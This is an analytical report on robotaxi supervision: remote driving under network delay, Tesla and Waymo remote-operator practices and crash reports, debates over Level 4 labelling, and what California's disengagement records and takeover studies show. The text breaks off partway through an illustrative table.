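The table is based on an assumed delay of 300 milliseconds for everything except the operator's reaction. The reaction takes another 1.7 seconds, as long as Uber's safety driver in Tempe took to brake after looking up, and the car then brakes firmly at 7 m/s².

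| Speed | Distance during the 300 ms delay | Delay plus reaction | Delay, reaction and braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 1.8 m | 1.8 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 8.9 m | 10 m |
| 35 mph | 4.7 m | 31 m | 49 m |

A driver sitting in the car would need about 44 metres to stop from 35 mph, so a delay of a third of a second adds only about a tenth to the stopping distance. The delay probably harms steering more than braking. An operator whose car is drifting towards the kerb sees the drift late, turns the wheel, sees no immediate effect and may turn it further. The car then turns too far and needs a correction the other way. Operators can learn to make small movements and wait for the result, but that works only at low speed and with nothing urgent ahead.

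### Experiments with delay

Real connections can be slower than 300 milliseconds. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), people drove a vehicle over an actual wireless network, using a gaming wheel and pedals while watching a camera stream. The video took about 300 milliseconds to reach them and their commands took about 100 to get back, about 400 in total. A car at 35 mph would travel 6.3 metres in that time. The researchers also artificially increased the command delay to as much as 500 milliseconds, which would raise the total to 800 milliseconds and the distance to 12.5 metres.

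The researchers used human operators because their earlier simulations had relied on a simple mathematical controller, which doesn't predict, adapt or hesitate as people do. The experiment did not separate the effects of delay and packet loss, where some data never arrives.

*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), which compares mobile networks with a short-range radio system for vehicles, cites earlier findings that remote driving tolerates small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. An operator can get used to a car that always responds a third of a second late, but not to one that responds after a tenth of a second on one corner and half a second on the next. Average latency is therefore a poor measure of how difficult a car is to drive remotely.

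Remote driving performance may not decline in proportion to network delay. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports this for control that relies on camera images, so good results at 200 milliseconds do not reliably predict results at 400.

*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) tested how well people steered a mobile robot under six levels of delay. Both speed and accuracy first worsened significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds, and accuracy kept falling as the delay increased. Judging by its statistics, the study appears to have had only ten participants, and steering a robot is different from driving a car in traffic. Still, the result is close to the 300 milliseconds that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cited as potentially dangerous for remote driving, a figure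 from a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues.

### When the connection drops

If the connection fails while a remote driver is at the controls, the car is moving with no driver. It has to detect the loss, for example by timing the gap since the last valid command, and stop without help. If it allows a gap of half a second, a car at 10 mph would travel 2.2 metres before reacting and another 1.4 metres while braking firmly. At 35 mph the total would be 25 metres. A shorter limit would reduce the total distance, but the car would also stop for briefer interruptions in the signal.

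Braking in a straight line is the crudest response to a lost connection, and a Level 4 ADS has to do better because on a bend this could take the car into the next lane. During remote assistance, the ADS is already driving when the connection fails, but during remote driving it must first take back control, so it needs to keep tracking its surroundings while the person drives.

California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* now requires the safety case for driverless testing or deployment to give the average and maximum latency between the car and its remote assistant, and to describe how the company tested that its operations can cope with these delays. The maximum is more useful than the average, since a connection that is usually fast can still be too slow at a critical moment. The safety case must also describe the training of any remote drivers.

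### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla explained its policy to Markey in a letter of 26 March 2026. Remote staff may take direct control as the "final escalation maneuver" after all other interventions have failed, according to Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*. TechSpot reports that, according to the letter, operators can take temporary control only at 2 mph or less and may drive at up to 10 mph if the ADS grants them direct access. Tesla gave no latency figure, so outsiders can't calculate how far its cars travel before the video reaches the operator.

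Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, and Tesla's reports describe five that happened while a remote operator was driving:

| Date and place | What the operator was doing | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Moving a car whose ADS would not go forward | Metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Helping with navigation | Barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
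| May 2026, Houston | Getting a car out of a dead-end road | Tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | Passing between a concrete mixer and a parked car | The parked car | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | Passing between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | 1 mph |

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three crashes, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* adds the two from August. The public learned of the first two only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash descriptions. Until then, Tesla had been the only ADS operator to redact all of them, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. The descriptions mostly helped Tesla, whose system was not at fault in most of the 17 crashes.

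The count was still five in late November, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post critical of the company. In at least four of the five, the car had already stopped or could not proceed when the operator took over. Tesla reported its system as "verified engaged" in all five, although a person was driving. In two, it did not mark a remote operator in the field meant for that information, so a search of only the coded fields would have missed them.

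Electrek points out that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision. The reports only cover crashes, so we can't use them to estimate how risky remote intervention is. Operators may have freed hundreds of cars without hitting anything. Tesla doesn't disclose how often they take over, so nobody else can calculate a collision rate.

Delay probably contributed little to the three most recent crashes. During a 300-millisecond delay, a car moves 27 centimetres at 2 mph and only 5 centimetres at 0.4 mph. More likely, the operators could not see a stump in the grass or judge a narrow gap on a screen. In the first two crashes, at 8 and 9 mph, a car would have moved more than a metre during the same delay, so delay could have contributed.

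A reasonable argument for allowing remote driving at these speeds is that a stuck car otherwise has to wait for someone to arrive by road, and a robotaxi that blocks a street for half an hour may do more harm than one that scrapes a dumpster. But mistakes at low speed can still be serious. The Cruise car that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street reached only 7.7 mph while dragging her, which would be within Tesla's limit. Before moving a car, a remote driver has to know that nobody is beside or underneath it, and cameras may not show that.

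### Waymo's one exception

Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that it had not used remote driving in which a human performs the dynamic driving task. Its letter describes one exception, in which a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt a stuck car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, to get it out of a traffic lane. Waymo says its staff have never used this function outside training.

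The function is hard to distinguish from remote driving. California defines a remote driver as someone outside the driver's seat who performs part or all of the driving task in real time, including braking, steering, accelerating and shifting gear. An agent who decides when and in which direction a car should creep forward seems to be performing part of that task. Waymo's statement is still consistent, because the company denies using remote driving on the road but does not deny having the means to do it.

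The two companies differ in what their staff have actually done. In more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021, Motorhead found no crash that happened while a remote operator was driving. This supports Waymo's account, but it does not prove that nobody at either company has ever driven a car remotely.

### Where Tesla's monitors sat

Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with a monitor in the front passenger seat, according to Klender's *Tesla launches public Robotaxi rides in Austin with no Safety Monitor*. These monitors had a kill switch to override the system, TechSpot reported, but could not steer from that seat. This may explain why the monitors in the fence and barricade crashes asked a remote operator for help. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* conflicts with Klender's account by placing both monitors behind the wheel,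 where they could have driven the cars themselves.

On 22 January 2026 Tesla began giving public rides in Austin with no monitor on board. At first only a few cars had no monitor, while others still carried one. Geo News reported in *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers* that riders also saw another car following theirs. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that by August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors.

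By Tesla's own figures, its mileage without monitors grew quickly after that. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the company claimed 380,000 miles in late July and more than one million by 3 September. By mid-October it was claiming 3.11 million.

Other Teslas still have a person at the wheel. In the San Francisco Bay Area, an employee sits in the driver's seat of the company's ride-hailing cars and uses FSD. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, attributes this to California's limits on unsupervised driving. Tesla also tests versions of the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, with a steering wheel, pedals and a test driver. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, lists crashes of these cars in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah.

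### Is a monitored robotaxi at Level 4?

Supporters of the Level 4 label can point to SAE's rule that a prototype takes the level of the intended product, even with a safety driver on board. Without such a rule, a car's level would change whenever an employee got in or out, even if the software, sensors and street stayed the same. In any case, Austin's monitors could not steer, so only the ADS controlled the car's path.

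Critics can answer that SAE's rule relies on intentions outsiders can't check, and that it concerns prototypes, whereas Tesla was carrying members of the public. A more fundamental objection is that watching the road is part of the dynamic driving task. If Tesla relied on a monitor to spot what the ADS missed, the ADS was not doing the whole task, whatever the company planned for later. A monitor in the passenger seat may also be a weaker safeguard than an ordinary Level 2 driver, because the monitor must stay just as alert but can only stop the car.

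Remote driving raises a similar objection, because an ADS that depends on a remote person for its fallback is not at Level 4. Motorhead accepts that the five crashes don't disqualify Tesla. This seems correct, because a car that stops safely and then needs a person to get it moving has already completed its own fallback. The answer would be different if operators had to take over moving cars to prevent collisions.

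The critics have the stronger argument about passengers. Someone getting into a robotaxi needs to know what is keeping it safe on that trip, and can't learn this from the maker's long-term intention.

### A test for supervision

A simple test avoids the question of intention: **if a person must notice the system's errors unprompted for the car to be safe, that person is supervising it.**

The word "unprompted" excludes people who wait for a request, such as a Level 3 user or one of Waymo's remote agents. The condition that the car's safety depends on the person excludes an engineer who rides along to take notes. It makes no difference where the person sits or whether they are in the car.

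A driver using FSD (Supervised) is clearly supervising, because they must notice when the system misses a red light or a stopped car, without any warning. Tesla's employees in the Bay Area are also supervising, however rarely they have to intervene.

The Austin monitors are harder to classify, because outsiders can't see which errors they caught or what would have happened without them. Until 22 January 2026, Tesla would not carry passengers in the same cars on the same streets without a monitor, so it presumably believed that the cars still needed one. It is therefore reasonable to treat the monitors before that date as supervisors.

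Once some cars were running empty, Tesla may have kept monitors in others as a precaution, or because it trusted those cars and routes less. A Cybercab with a monitor on board drove into a large, water-filled pothole in August 2026, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. The monitor did not prevent that error, but it is unclear from the crash alone whether preventing such errors was the monitor's job.

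Crash rates are only weak evidence of how much the monitors contributed. Jacobs gives nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles with monitors between July and November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles. Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes in nearly two million miles up to September 2026, or about one every 80,000 miles. The rate did not rise when the monitors left, but the software had changed and Tesla could remove monitors first where its cars did best. Many of the crashes were also trivial or somebody else's fault. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* gives a median speed before the crash of 1 mph, and a highest speed of 29 mph, across all 43 reports in the ADS data.

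Tesla's cars without on-board monitors are unsupervised only if nobody elsewhere is doing the monitor's job. An employee in a following car who had to watch for errors and could stop the robotaxi would have been supervising it. Remote staff who continuously watched live video, ready to step in, would also be supervising. If Tesla's remote staff act only when a car asks for help, the ADS is driving unsupervised, and the current Austin service fits the Level 4 description.

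A car that passes the test can still be unsafe, because the test only establishes that no person is catching the errors. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition, opened on 9 October, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are involved and has not yet decided whether to investigate. A car running FSD (Supervised) has a driver to notice the sign and slow down, but in an empty car the ADS has to do this.

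### Who decides the category

Companies largely decide how their own crashes are categorized in the federal data. NHTSA counts a crash as Level 2 when the reporting company enters driver assistance as the type of system engaged. The eight Cybercab crashes reported by November 2026 are therefore split between two files, with four from the Robotaxi service under ADS and four with test drivers under Level 2.

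This affects how Tesla's record looks. AutoGuide reports that both Cybercab crashes with injuries are in the Level 2 file, and Tesla redacted the descriptions of all four crashes there. Tesla's safety report of 21 October claims no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles, but it excludes miles driven with monitors or test drivers. Motorhead disputes even this narrower claim, citing a driverless crash in the federal reports that sent someone to hospital for treatment.

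California's DMV, by contrast, can look beyond the maker's label and consider outside evidence, including media reports. It also requires a test driver to be in the driver's seat, which it defines as a position inside the vehicle from which a person can perform the driving task. A monitor in the passenger seat with only a kill switch would not qualify, so a company testing an ADS with Austin's arrangement in California would need a driverless permit.

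A car with a remote driver is harder to classify under the same rules. A car is in "autonomous mode" only while the ADS performs the driving task, and in "conventional mode" only while a driver in the driver's seat controls it. Neither definition applies when a remote person does all the driving.

The DMV's wider powers could matter for Tesla's Bay Area cars, which the company runs with FSD and a human driver. The state's rules also cover vehicles whose makers are aiming for Levels 3 to 5, so the DMV could treat the driverless service in Austin as evidence of that aim. This would not be conclusive, because the robotaxis run a modified version of FSD, and a system used on one set of streets may be much more developed than a related system used on another. But Tesla could not settle the question just by calling the Bay Area system Level 2.

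## What disengagement records show about the failures supervisors catch

Most errors that supervisors catch go unrecorded, but California required companies testing an ADS on its public roads to file annual reports of every time automated driving ended because of a failure or for safety. This requirement lasted from 2014 until the DMV changed its regulations in April 2026. Most of the cars had a safety driver at the wheel, so the reports mainly list what trained supervisors caught or thought they had caught.

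### What a record contained

The law defined a disengagement as the car leaving autonomous mode because it had detected a failure of its own technology, or because safety required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For a driverless car, the California State Assembly explains, the term covered any deactivation needed for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. A driver who took over to park at the depot at the end of a shift did not have to report it.

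The California Code of Regulations specifies what each record must contain. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) lists the fields as companies filled them in. This study for the US Department of Transportation is the most detailed analysis of recent records. The entries below are invented to show the format.

| Field | Example |
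|---|---|
| Company, permit number, vehicle and date | Company A, permit 000, test car 7, 14 March |
| Can the vehicle operate without a driver? | No |
| Was a driver present? | Yes |
| Who initiated the disengagement? | Test driver (the other options were the ADS, a remote operator and a passenger) |
| Where did it happen? | Street |
| What facts caused it? | The car did not slow down for a van reversing out of a driveway |

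Under the regulations, companies had to write the last entry in plain language, with enough detail for a non-technical reader to understand what had triggered the disengagement. They seldom gave that much detail. The DMV supplied no list of causes, so each company gave its drivers its own prompts, and many reused the same few phrases. Khan and colleagues counted only 238 distinct descriptions in the 8,216 reports for 2022, so each description was used for about 35 disengagements on average.

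The records also had no field for the car's speed, its distance from the hazard or the driver's reaction time. A record could show that a driver took over because another car cut in, but not whether the driver had three seconds to spare or half a second.

### The last full year of reports

The final complete set of reports covers 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in that period, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). About 4.19 million of those miles were driverless. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) records 4,498,066 miles for the previous year, of which 552,895, or 12%, were driverless. Nearly half the test miles in the final period were therefore driven without a supervisor in the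 car whose corrections could be counted.

The DMV says it does not intend the reports for comparing companies, and its announcement gives no company totals. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, extracts these totals for three of the main developers. The group published them while criticising a ballot measure by Uber, Nuro's partner, that would limit liability for crashes.

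| Company | Test miles | Disengagements |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 |

The miles in the table add up to 4.72 million, which is close to the 9 million minus the driverless miles, so the table probably covers only testing with a driver on board. Nuro accounts for 3% of those miles and 56% of the disengagements.

The legal definition of a disengagement covers those that the ADS started as well as those that a person started. Neither the DMV's announcement nor Consumer Watchdog's figures show how many a person started. Consumer Watchdog says in its headline that Nuro could not go 700 miles "without human intervention", which assumes that people started all 244 disengagements.

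### Who ended automated driving

Three studies have worked out how disengagements in earlier years split between people and software. Khan and colleagues summarise one of them, *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements* (Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, 2020). *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) covers a later and much larger sample, and Khan's team's own analysis covers 2022 and 2023.

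| Period | Disengagements analysed | Started by a human |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 to November 2018 | 5,731 | 75% |
| 2019 to 2022 | About 39,000 | 77% |
| 2022 | 8,216 | 89% |
| 2023 | 6,562 | 84% |

Different companies dominate the reports in different years, so the rise does not show that the software became worse at detecting its own errors. Apple submitted 73% of the 2022 reports and 49% of the 2023 reports. But Apple alone does not explain why people started most disengagements. Even if its drivers had started every one of its disengagements, people would still have started at least 58% of the other companies' disengagements in 2022 and about two thirds in 2023.

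In a human-initiated disengagement, the ADS was still driving when the person stepped in. It may have missed the problem, detected it but reacted too late, or been about to do the right thing. Companies told their drivers to take over whenever they were in doubt, and Khan and colleagues say many takeovers were cautious. Supervisors should act this way because they have little time to wait and see. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* also refers to the overreporting of routine deactivations that had nothing to do with safety.

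Needless takeovers would have to be very common to overturn the basic finding, though. Even if we discard half of the human takeovers in 2022 and 2023 as unnecessary, people still started more than 70% of the remaining disengagements.

Companies used their own methods to separate necessary takeovers from the rest. Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, and did not report cases where the result was harmless. If it still did so in 2025, its 174 disengagements may be a much more selective list than Nuro's 244. One weakness of this method is that the simulation relies on assumptions about how other road users would have behaved.

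*DRARL* (2025), a paper on training driving software with disengagement data, describes another method. The method checks whether anything near the car moved differently from how such objects have usually moved. If nothing did, it classes the disengagement as "casual". It recognised 92.5% of 2,400 frames of casual disengagements, and 99.7% when it assumed that only objects within 20 metres could have caused a takeover. That assumption may suit a slow junction, but it would be a poor one at 30 mph, where an alert driver needs about 36 metres to react and stop. A driver who sensibly took over for something 40 metres ahead would appear to have had no reason.

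### What the driver had to notice

According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, a test driver has three things to monitor: the surroundings, the car's steering and brakes, and how the ADS responds to those surroundings. Which of these reveals a failure depends on the kind of failure. Khan and colleagues sorted the stated causes of disengagements by the part of the driving task that had gone wrong. The shares below exclude reports with no known cause.

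| Stated cause | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: missing or misreading an object, lane or signal | 21% | 13% |
| Prediction: misjudging what another road user would do | 19% | 31% |
| Planning: choosing a bad manoeuvre or path | 29% | 8% |
| Localisation: errors in the map or in the car's position | 11% | 6% |
| Control: steering, braking or speed | 7% | 17% |
| System: hardware, software or performance faults | 12% | 24% |
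| Causes outside the ADS, such as a driver running a red light | 2% | 1% |

Some of the companies' descriptions also include the traffic situation, which gives an idea of what the driver was looking at. The records contain no speeds or distances, so the timings below are illustrative.

Most perception errors in 2022 involved an object that the ADS had missed or misidentified, and another 197 reports concerned traffic lights at junctions. The descriptions include cars parked too close to the lane or double-parked. The driver can easily see such a car but, as with the stationary van in the earlier example, it is harder to realise in time that the ADS has not detected it. At 30 mph, the driver needs to realise this from about 36 metres away.

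Perception can also fail in the opposite way, when the ADS detects a "ghost object" that isn't there. The car then brakes with nothing in its way and could be hit from behind. The supervisor has to confirm that the road ahead is clear, then cancel the braking before the next car arrives.

Prediction errors give the driver less time. The ADS has usually detected the other road user but wrongly predicts that they will carry on as before. The companies' descriptions include a human driver cutting in and a bus merging in front of the test car. *DRARL* puts the start of one such problem at the moment a neighbouring vehicle began to overtake, when the software had predicted it would stay in its lane, and the start of another at the moment a pedestrian began to speed up. Suppose a car in the next lane is one metre from the line and moving sideways at one metre per second. It will cross in a second,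 less time than the safety driver in Tempe took to brake after looking up. A supervisor therefore has to act on something earlier than the sideways movement, such as a slow lorry in front of the other car, which gives its driver a reason to pull out.

In a planning error, the ADS may detect and predict everything correctly but still plan a bad manoeuvre. In 2022, 1,003 reports described a failure to yield to another road user, nearly as many as described a general problem with planning the car's motion. One example is a test car changing lanes while another car approaches fast from behind. If the test car is doing 30 mph and the other is 40 metres back at 45 mph, the other car will catch up in about six seconds. That is plenty of time for the supervisor to intervene, provided they check the mirror as soon as the test car signals, since they can't see the danger by watching the road ahead.

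In 2022, 682 of the 894 reported localisation problems arose because the map did not match the street. A driver may be able to spot such a mismatch well in advance, for example from fresh lane markings that the map is unlikely to include. Otherwise, the next sign is the car drifting. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side, so if it drifts sideways at half a metre per second, it reaches the line in 1.6 seconds.

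In a control error, the ADS chooses a reasonable path but the car does not follow it accurately. The car may wander in its lane or brake too late. Drivers can feel these errors more easily than they can see them, and a driver whose hands are hovering over the wheel can notice the wheel moving the wrong way before the car has gone far.

Drivers also had to step in for many hardware and software faults, which an ADS ought to report by itself. For 2023, Khan and colleagues counted 1,580 disengagements from system faults, while the ADS started only 1,087 disengagements of any kind. Even if all of those were due to faults, people must have started at least 493 of the system-fault disengagements. Some of those drivers may have been responding to a warning on a screen, which the records would not show.

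Exits from the operational design domain hardly appear in disengagement records. Only nine reports in 2022 listed one as the problem, and Boggs and colleagues left such cases out of their sample. A likely reason is that safety drivers switch the ADS off before they reach a known limit, such as the edge of the test area, and switching it off this way does not count as a disengagement. Drivers need more judgement when the limit is not fixed, as when heavy rain starts, but they will often have minutes rather than seconds to see it coming.

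### Errors without a fault

Disengagement records give some indication of how often an ADS makes errors that its self-checks cannot find. In a study of more than 2,500 reports from 2021, which Khan and colleagues also summarise, researchers separated faults in hardware or software from "insufficiencies", in which everything worked as designed but the design was not good enough. Insufficiencies caused 69% of the disengagements and faults caused 14%. In another 8%, the ADS correctly handed over control by itself with no danger to anyone, and the cause of the remaining 9% was unclear.

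About half of the insufficiencies were mistakes in the car's model of its surroundings, including where other road users were heading. Another 43% were bad motion plans, 6% were errors about traffic rules and 1% concerned the operational design domain. The written reports were often ambiguous, so the researchers then watched more than ten hours of public videos of automated cars on real roads and found a similar pattern. The videos offer only modest support, because people who publish them probably favour the interesting moments, but they do not depend on the companies' wording.

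An insufficiency triggers no alarm, which helps to explain why humans initiated a large share of the disengagements. Backup computers and duplicate brakes would not have prevented most of the disengagements in the 2021 reports. Removing the supervisor safely depends much more on making insufficiencies rare and having the car slow down when uncertainty is high.

### How far to trust the stated causes

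The split between perception, prediction and planning is much less reliable. Apple attributed 25% of its disengagements to prediction in 2022 and 60% in 2023, while the share it attributed to planning fell from 32% to 8%. Its software may have changed, but Khan and colleagues also noticed that companies changed the prompts they gave their drivers between the two years. At Motional, system faults accounted for 90% of reports in one year and 95% in the next. Waymo attributed more than half of its disengagements to control in both years. These companies were all driving cars in city traffic, so it is hard to believe that their systems failed in such different ways.

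The overall results also depend on the mix of companies. Bosch alone wrote 137 of the 304 distinct descriptions for 2023, most of them about control. In both years, the companies tested on different roads and with different aims. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) identifies the same problem in earlier analyses of the records.

Some disengagement descriptions don't include a cause. Kohanpour and colleagues classed 39% of their roughly 39,000 disengagements as "operator takeover", which only repeats that the operator took over. This was the largest class, well ahead of planning errors at 17%. The problem was worse in the early years. Companies reported 159,840 disengagements between September 2014 and November 2018, and about 147,000 came from two testers who labelled every human takeover this way. Boggs and colleagues had to exclude these, along with planned tests and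 several other groups, which left a small sample. In that sample, planning problems caused 35% of disengagements, software and hardware 26%, and perception 21%.

A safety driver may describe a disengagement honestly and in detail but still name the wrong cause, because the driver sees only what the car does. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software misclassified the pedestrian, failed to predict her path and then delayed braking, which are problems of perception, prediction and planning. A driver who had taken over in time might have reported any of the three, or only that the car did not slow down.

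Repeated stock phrases can also raise the measured accuracy of automated sorting. Khan and colleagues gave Google's large language model Gemini Pro examples from 2022 and had it classify the 2023 reports. Its classifications matched the human reviewers' for about 95% of all reports, but for only 74% to 78% of the distinct descriptions. The first figure is higher partly because classifying one common phrase correctly counts hundreds of times.

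The studies do agree that hardware and software faults cause a minority of disengagements. Their share ranges from 2% in Kohanpour and colleagues' sample to 26% in Boggs and colleagues' sample. This range makes any single percentage doubtful, but none of the samples suggests that supervisors spend most of their effort on such faults.

### Disengagements and crashes

A person might have prevented a crash by disengaging the system, so researchers have tried to relate disengagements to crashes. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) cites a finding of one accident for every 178 disengagements. It also mentions more than 160,000 disengagements and just over 100 accident reports since 2014, which would be closer to one for every 1,600.

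The ratio of crashes to disengagements depends mostly on which records are counted. Between 2014 and 2018, test cars had 124 crashes, or one for every 1,289 disengagements. Without the 147,000 reports from the two companies that labelled every disengagement "operator takeover", the ratio becomes one for every 104. Excluding those reports changes the ratio twelvefold but leaves the number of crashes the same, so the ratio can't be the probability that a disengagement will end in a crash.

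The crashes and the disengagements may also have different causes. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to research cited by the California State Assembly. In some of these, the automated car may have braked unnecessarily, but in others the driver behind was probably following too closely, and supervising the automated car would not have helped. To find out which errors lead to crashes, researchers would need to match individual disengagements and crashes by cause and situation, which Khan and colleagues planned to do next.

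### Takeovers in ordinary Level 2 cars

California's disengagement reports never covered the most common kind of supervision, which is owners correcting driver-assistance systems in their own cars. Companies did not have to report on systems below Level 3. The same exemption covers the employees who supervise FSD in Tesla's Bay Area ride-hailing cars, as long as that system counts as Level 2.

Commercial driverless service was also exempt, because the reporting duty applied to testing, not to vehicles operating under a deployment permit. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* puts passenger travel in the state's driverless taxis at nearly five million miles a month by September 2025. Waymo's paying passengers therefore travelled further in one month than its cars with test drivers did in the whole of the last reporting year. These taxis have no supervisor on board,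 but records of their failures would have shown what still goes wrong without one.

Researchers have had to collect their own data on Level 2 takeovers. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. Some of the drivers were in Tampa, Florida, and others contributed recordings of their own journeys. Their cars were fitted with openpilot, a driver-assistance system that can also record what a car's factory system does. About two thirds of the takeovers involved factory systems. Each recording runs from ten seconds before the system switched off to ten seconds after, with video of the road and measurements of speed, steering and braking.

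Many takeovers had nothing to do with an error. Wang and Zhou set aside those where the driver wanted to turn or change lanes, or had to stop at a red light that the system could not handle, along with unclear recordings. This left 6,206 takeovers in which the car continued along its lane or behind another vehicle. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver started to act before the system switched off. The person also usually acted first in the California records. The two percentages are not directly comparable, however, because Wang and Zhou count a light touch of the brake to slow down more comfortably, which would not have counted as a disengagement in California.

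The recordings also include the timing that California's records lack. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Time to collision is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which it is shrinking, so a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has four seconds. In 78.5% of these takeovers, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. When the driver braked, time to collision reached its lowest point on average about 1.2 seconds after the system had switched off.

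The danger continues after a driver takes control, because the brakes need time to work and the driver may press the pedal too lightly at first. At 30 mph, a car covers 16 metres in 1.2 seconds. The takeovers did not necessarily make things worse, because drivers step in when a gap is closing, and it would often have kept closing for a moment whoever was driving.

Wang and Zhou also asked whether drivers take over when the system behaves differently from the way they would. They fitted a standard mathematical model to drivers' braking after takeover in 822 cases where the car kept following the same vehicle. The model is based on "looming", the closing speed divided by the gap, which corresponds to how quickly the car ahead seems to grow. In the example above, looming is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25 per second. Given the actual movement of the car in front, the model predicted the gap over five seconds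 with a typical error of 1.34 metres.

The study then applied the model to driving with the system on, simulating one second of human driving from the same starting position. Takeovers were more likely when looming under the system grew beyond what the model predicted for a human driver. Drivers seem to intervene when the car approaches more aggressively than they would. A takeover can therefore reflect either a difference in driving style or a mistake by the system, and a smoother system might reduce takeovers without being any better at recognising hazards.

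The sample has its own biases. People who install recording equipment and share their journeys are probably more interested in the technology than most owners, and may watch it more closely. The cameras face the road, so the recordings don't show whether the driver had been looking at it. Each recording covers only the time around a takeover, so errors that nobody noticed are missing unless the driver happened to take over soon afterwards.

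The results combine cars from 23 makes and do not show how often drivers correct FSD (Supervised). A tally kept by Tesla owners could provide an estimate, but it would share the bias towards enthusiasts, and each owner would decide which takeovers had been necessary. Owners also choose their routes, and a cautious owner may switch the system off before a difficult junction and so never record a failure there. An independent tester could drive a fixed route and apply one definition of a necessary takeover. To compare the next software version, the tester would have to repeat the whole route in similar traffic, with a driver equally willing to wait before taking over.

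## Whether disengagement rates measure safety, and what California now collects instead

For a quick verdict from California's disengagement reports, people usually divided a company's test miles by its disengagements. The resulting figure depends on much besides safety, and California stopped collecting it in April 2026. For the last full year, Consumer Watchdog gives 60,682 miles per disengagement for Zoox, 19,234 for Waymo and 646 for Nuro. Zoox's figure is about three times Waymo's and 94 times Nuro's, but those ratios don't measure relative safety.

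### Why miles per disengagement misleads

Companies largely decided which disengagements to count. They had to report a driver's takeover if safe operation required it, but they made that judgement themselves afterwards. Waymo left out takeovers that it judged harmless after running simulations, while a more cautious company might report every one. Two companies with identical cars could publish very different rates.

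A disengagement rate depends on the drivers as much as on the software. Suppose two crews each drive 10,000 miles with the same system, and it makes ten dangerous errors with each crew. The first crew takes over whenever it has any doubt, 40 times in all, and catches all ten errors. The second waits for clear evidence, takes over 12 times, and misses one error, which causes a crash. The first crew scores 250 miles per disengagement and the second scores 833. A company could therefore improve its score by telling its drivers to wait longer, which would make crashes more likely.

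Zoox's rate is also uncertain because it had only 20 disengagements. If disengagements occur at random, Zoox could easily have 12 in one year and 30 in another without any change in underlying performance, so its true average could be anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement.

Companies have made similar complaints for years, including some with low disengagement rates. Cruise reported 0.082 disengagements per 1,000 miles for 2019, and Aurora reported 10.6, about 130 times as many. Cruise called it a myth that disengagements give a meaningful signal of readiness for commercial service, and Aurora called the idea "misguided", according to The Verge Today's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*. Unlike Aurora, Cruise had no obvious reason to dislike the comparison, since its rate was low.

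### A better rate from easier roads

A company's choice of test roads can change its disengagement rate more than any improvement in the software. Suppose, for example, that a hypothetical company's cars disengage once every 500 miles on city streets and once every 10,000 miles on freeways. If the company splits 100,000 test miles equally between the two in its first year and drives most of its test miles on freeways in its second, its overall rate falls even if the software stays the same.

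| | City miles | City disengagements | Freeway miles | Freeway disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50,000 | 100 | 50,000 | 5 | 952 |
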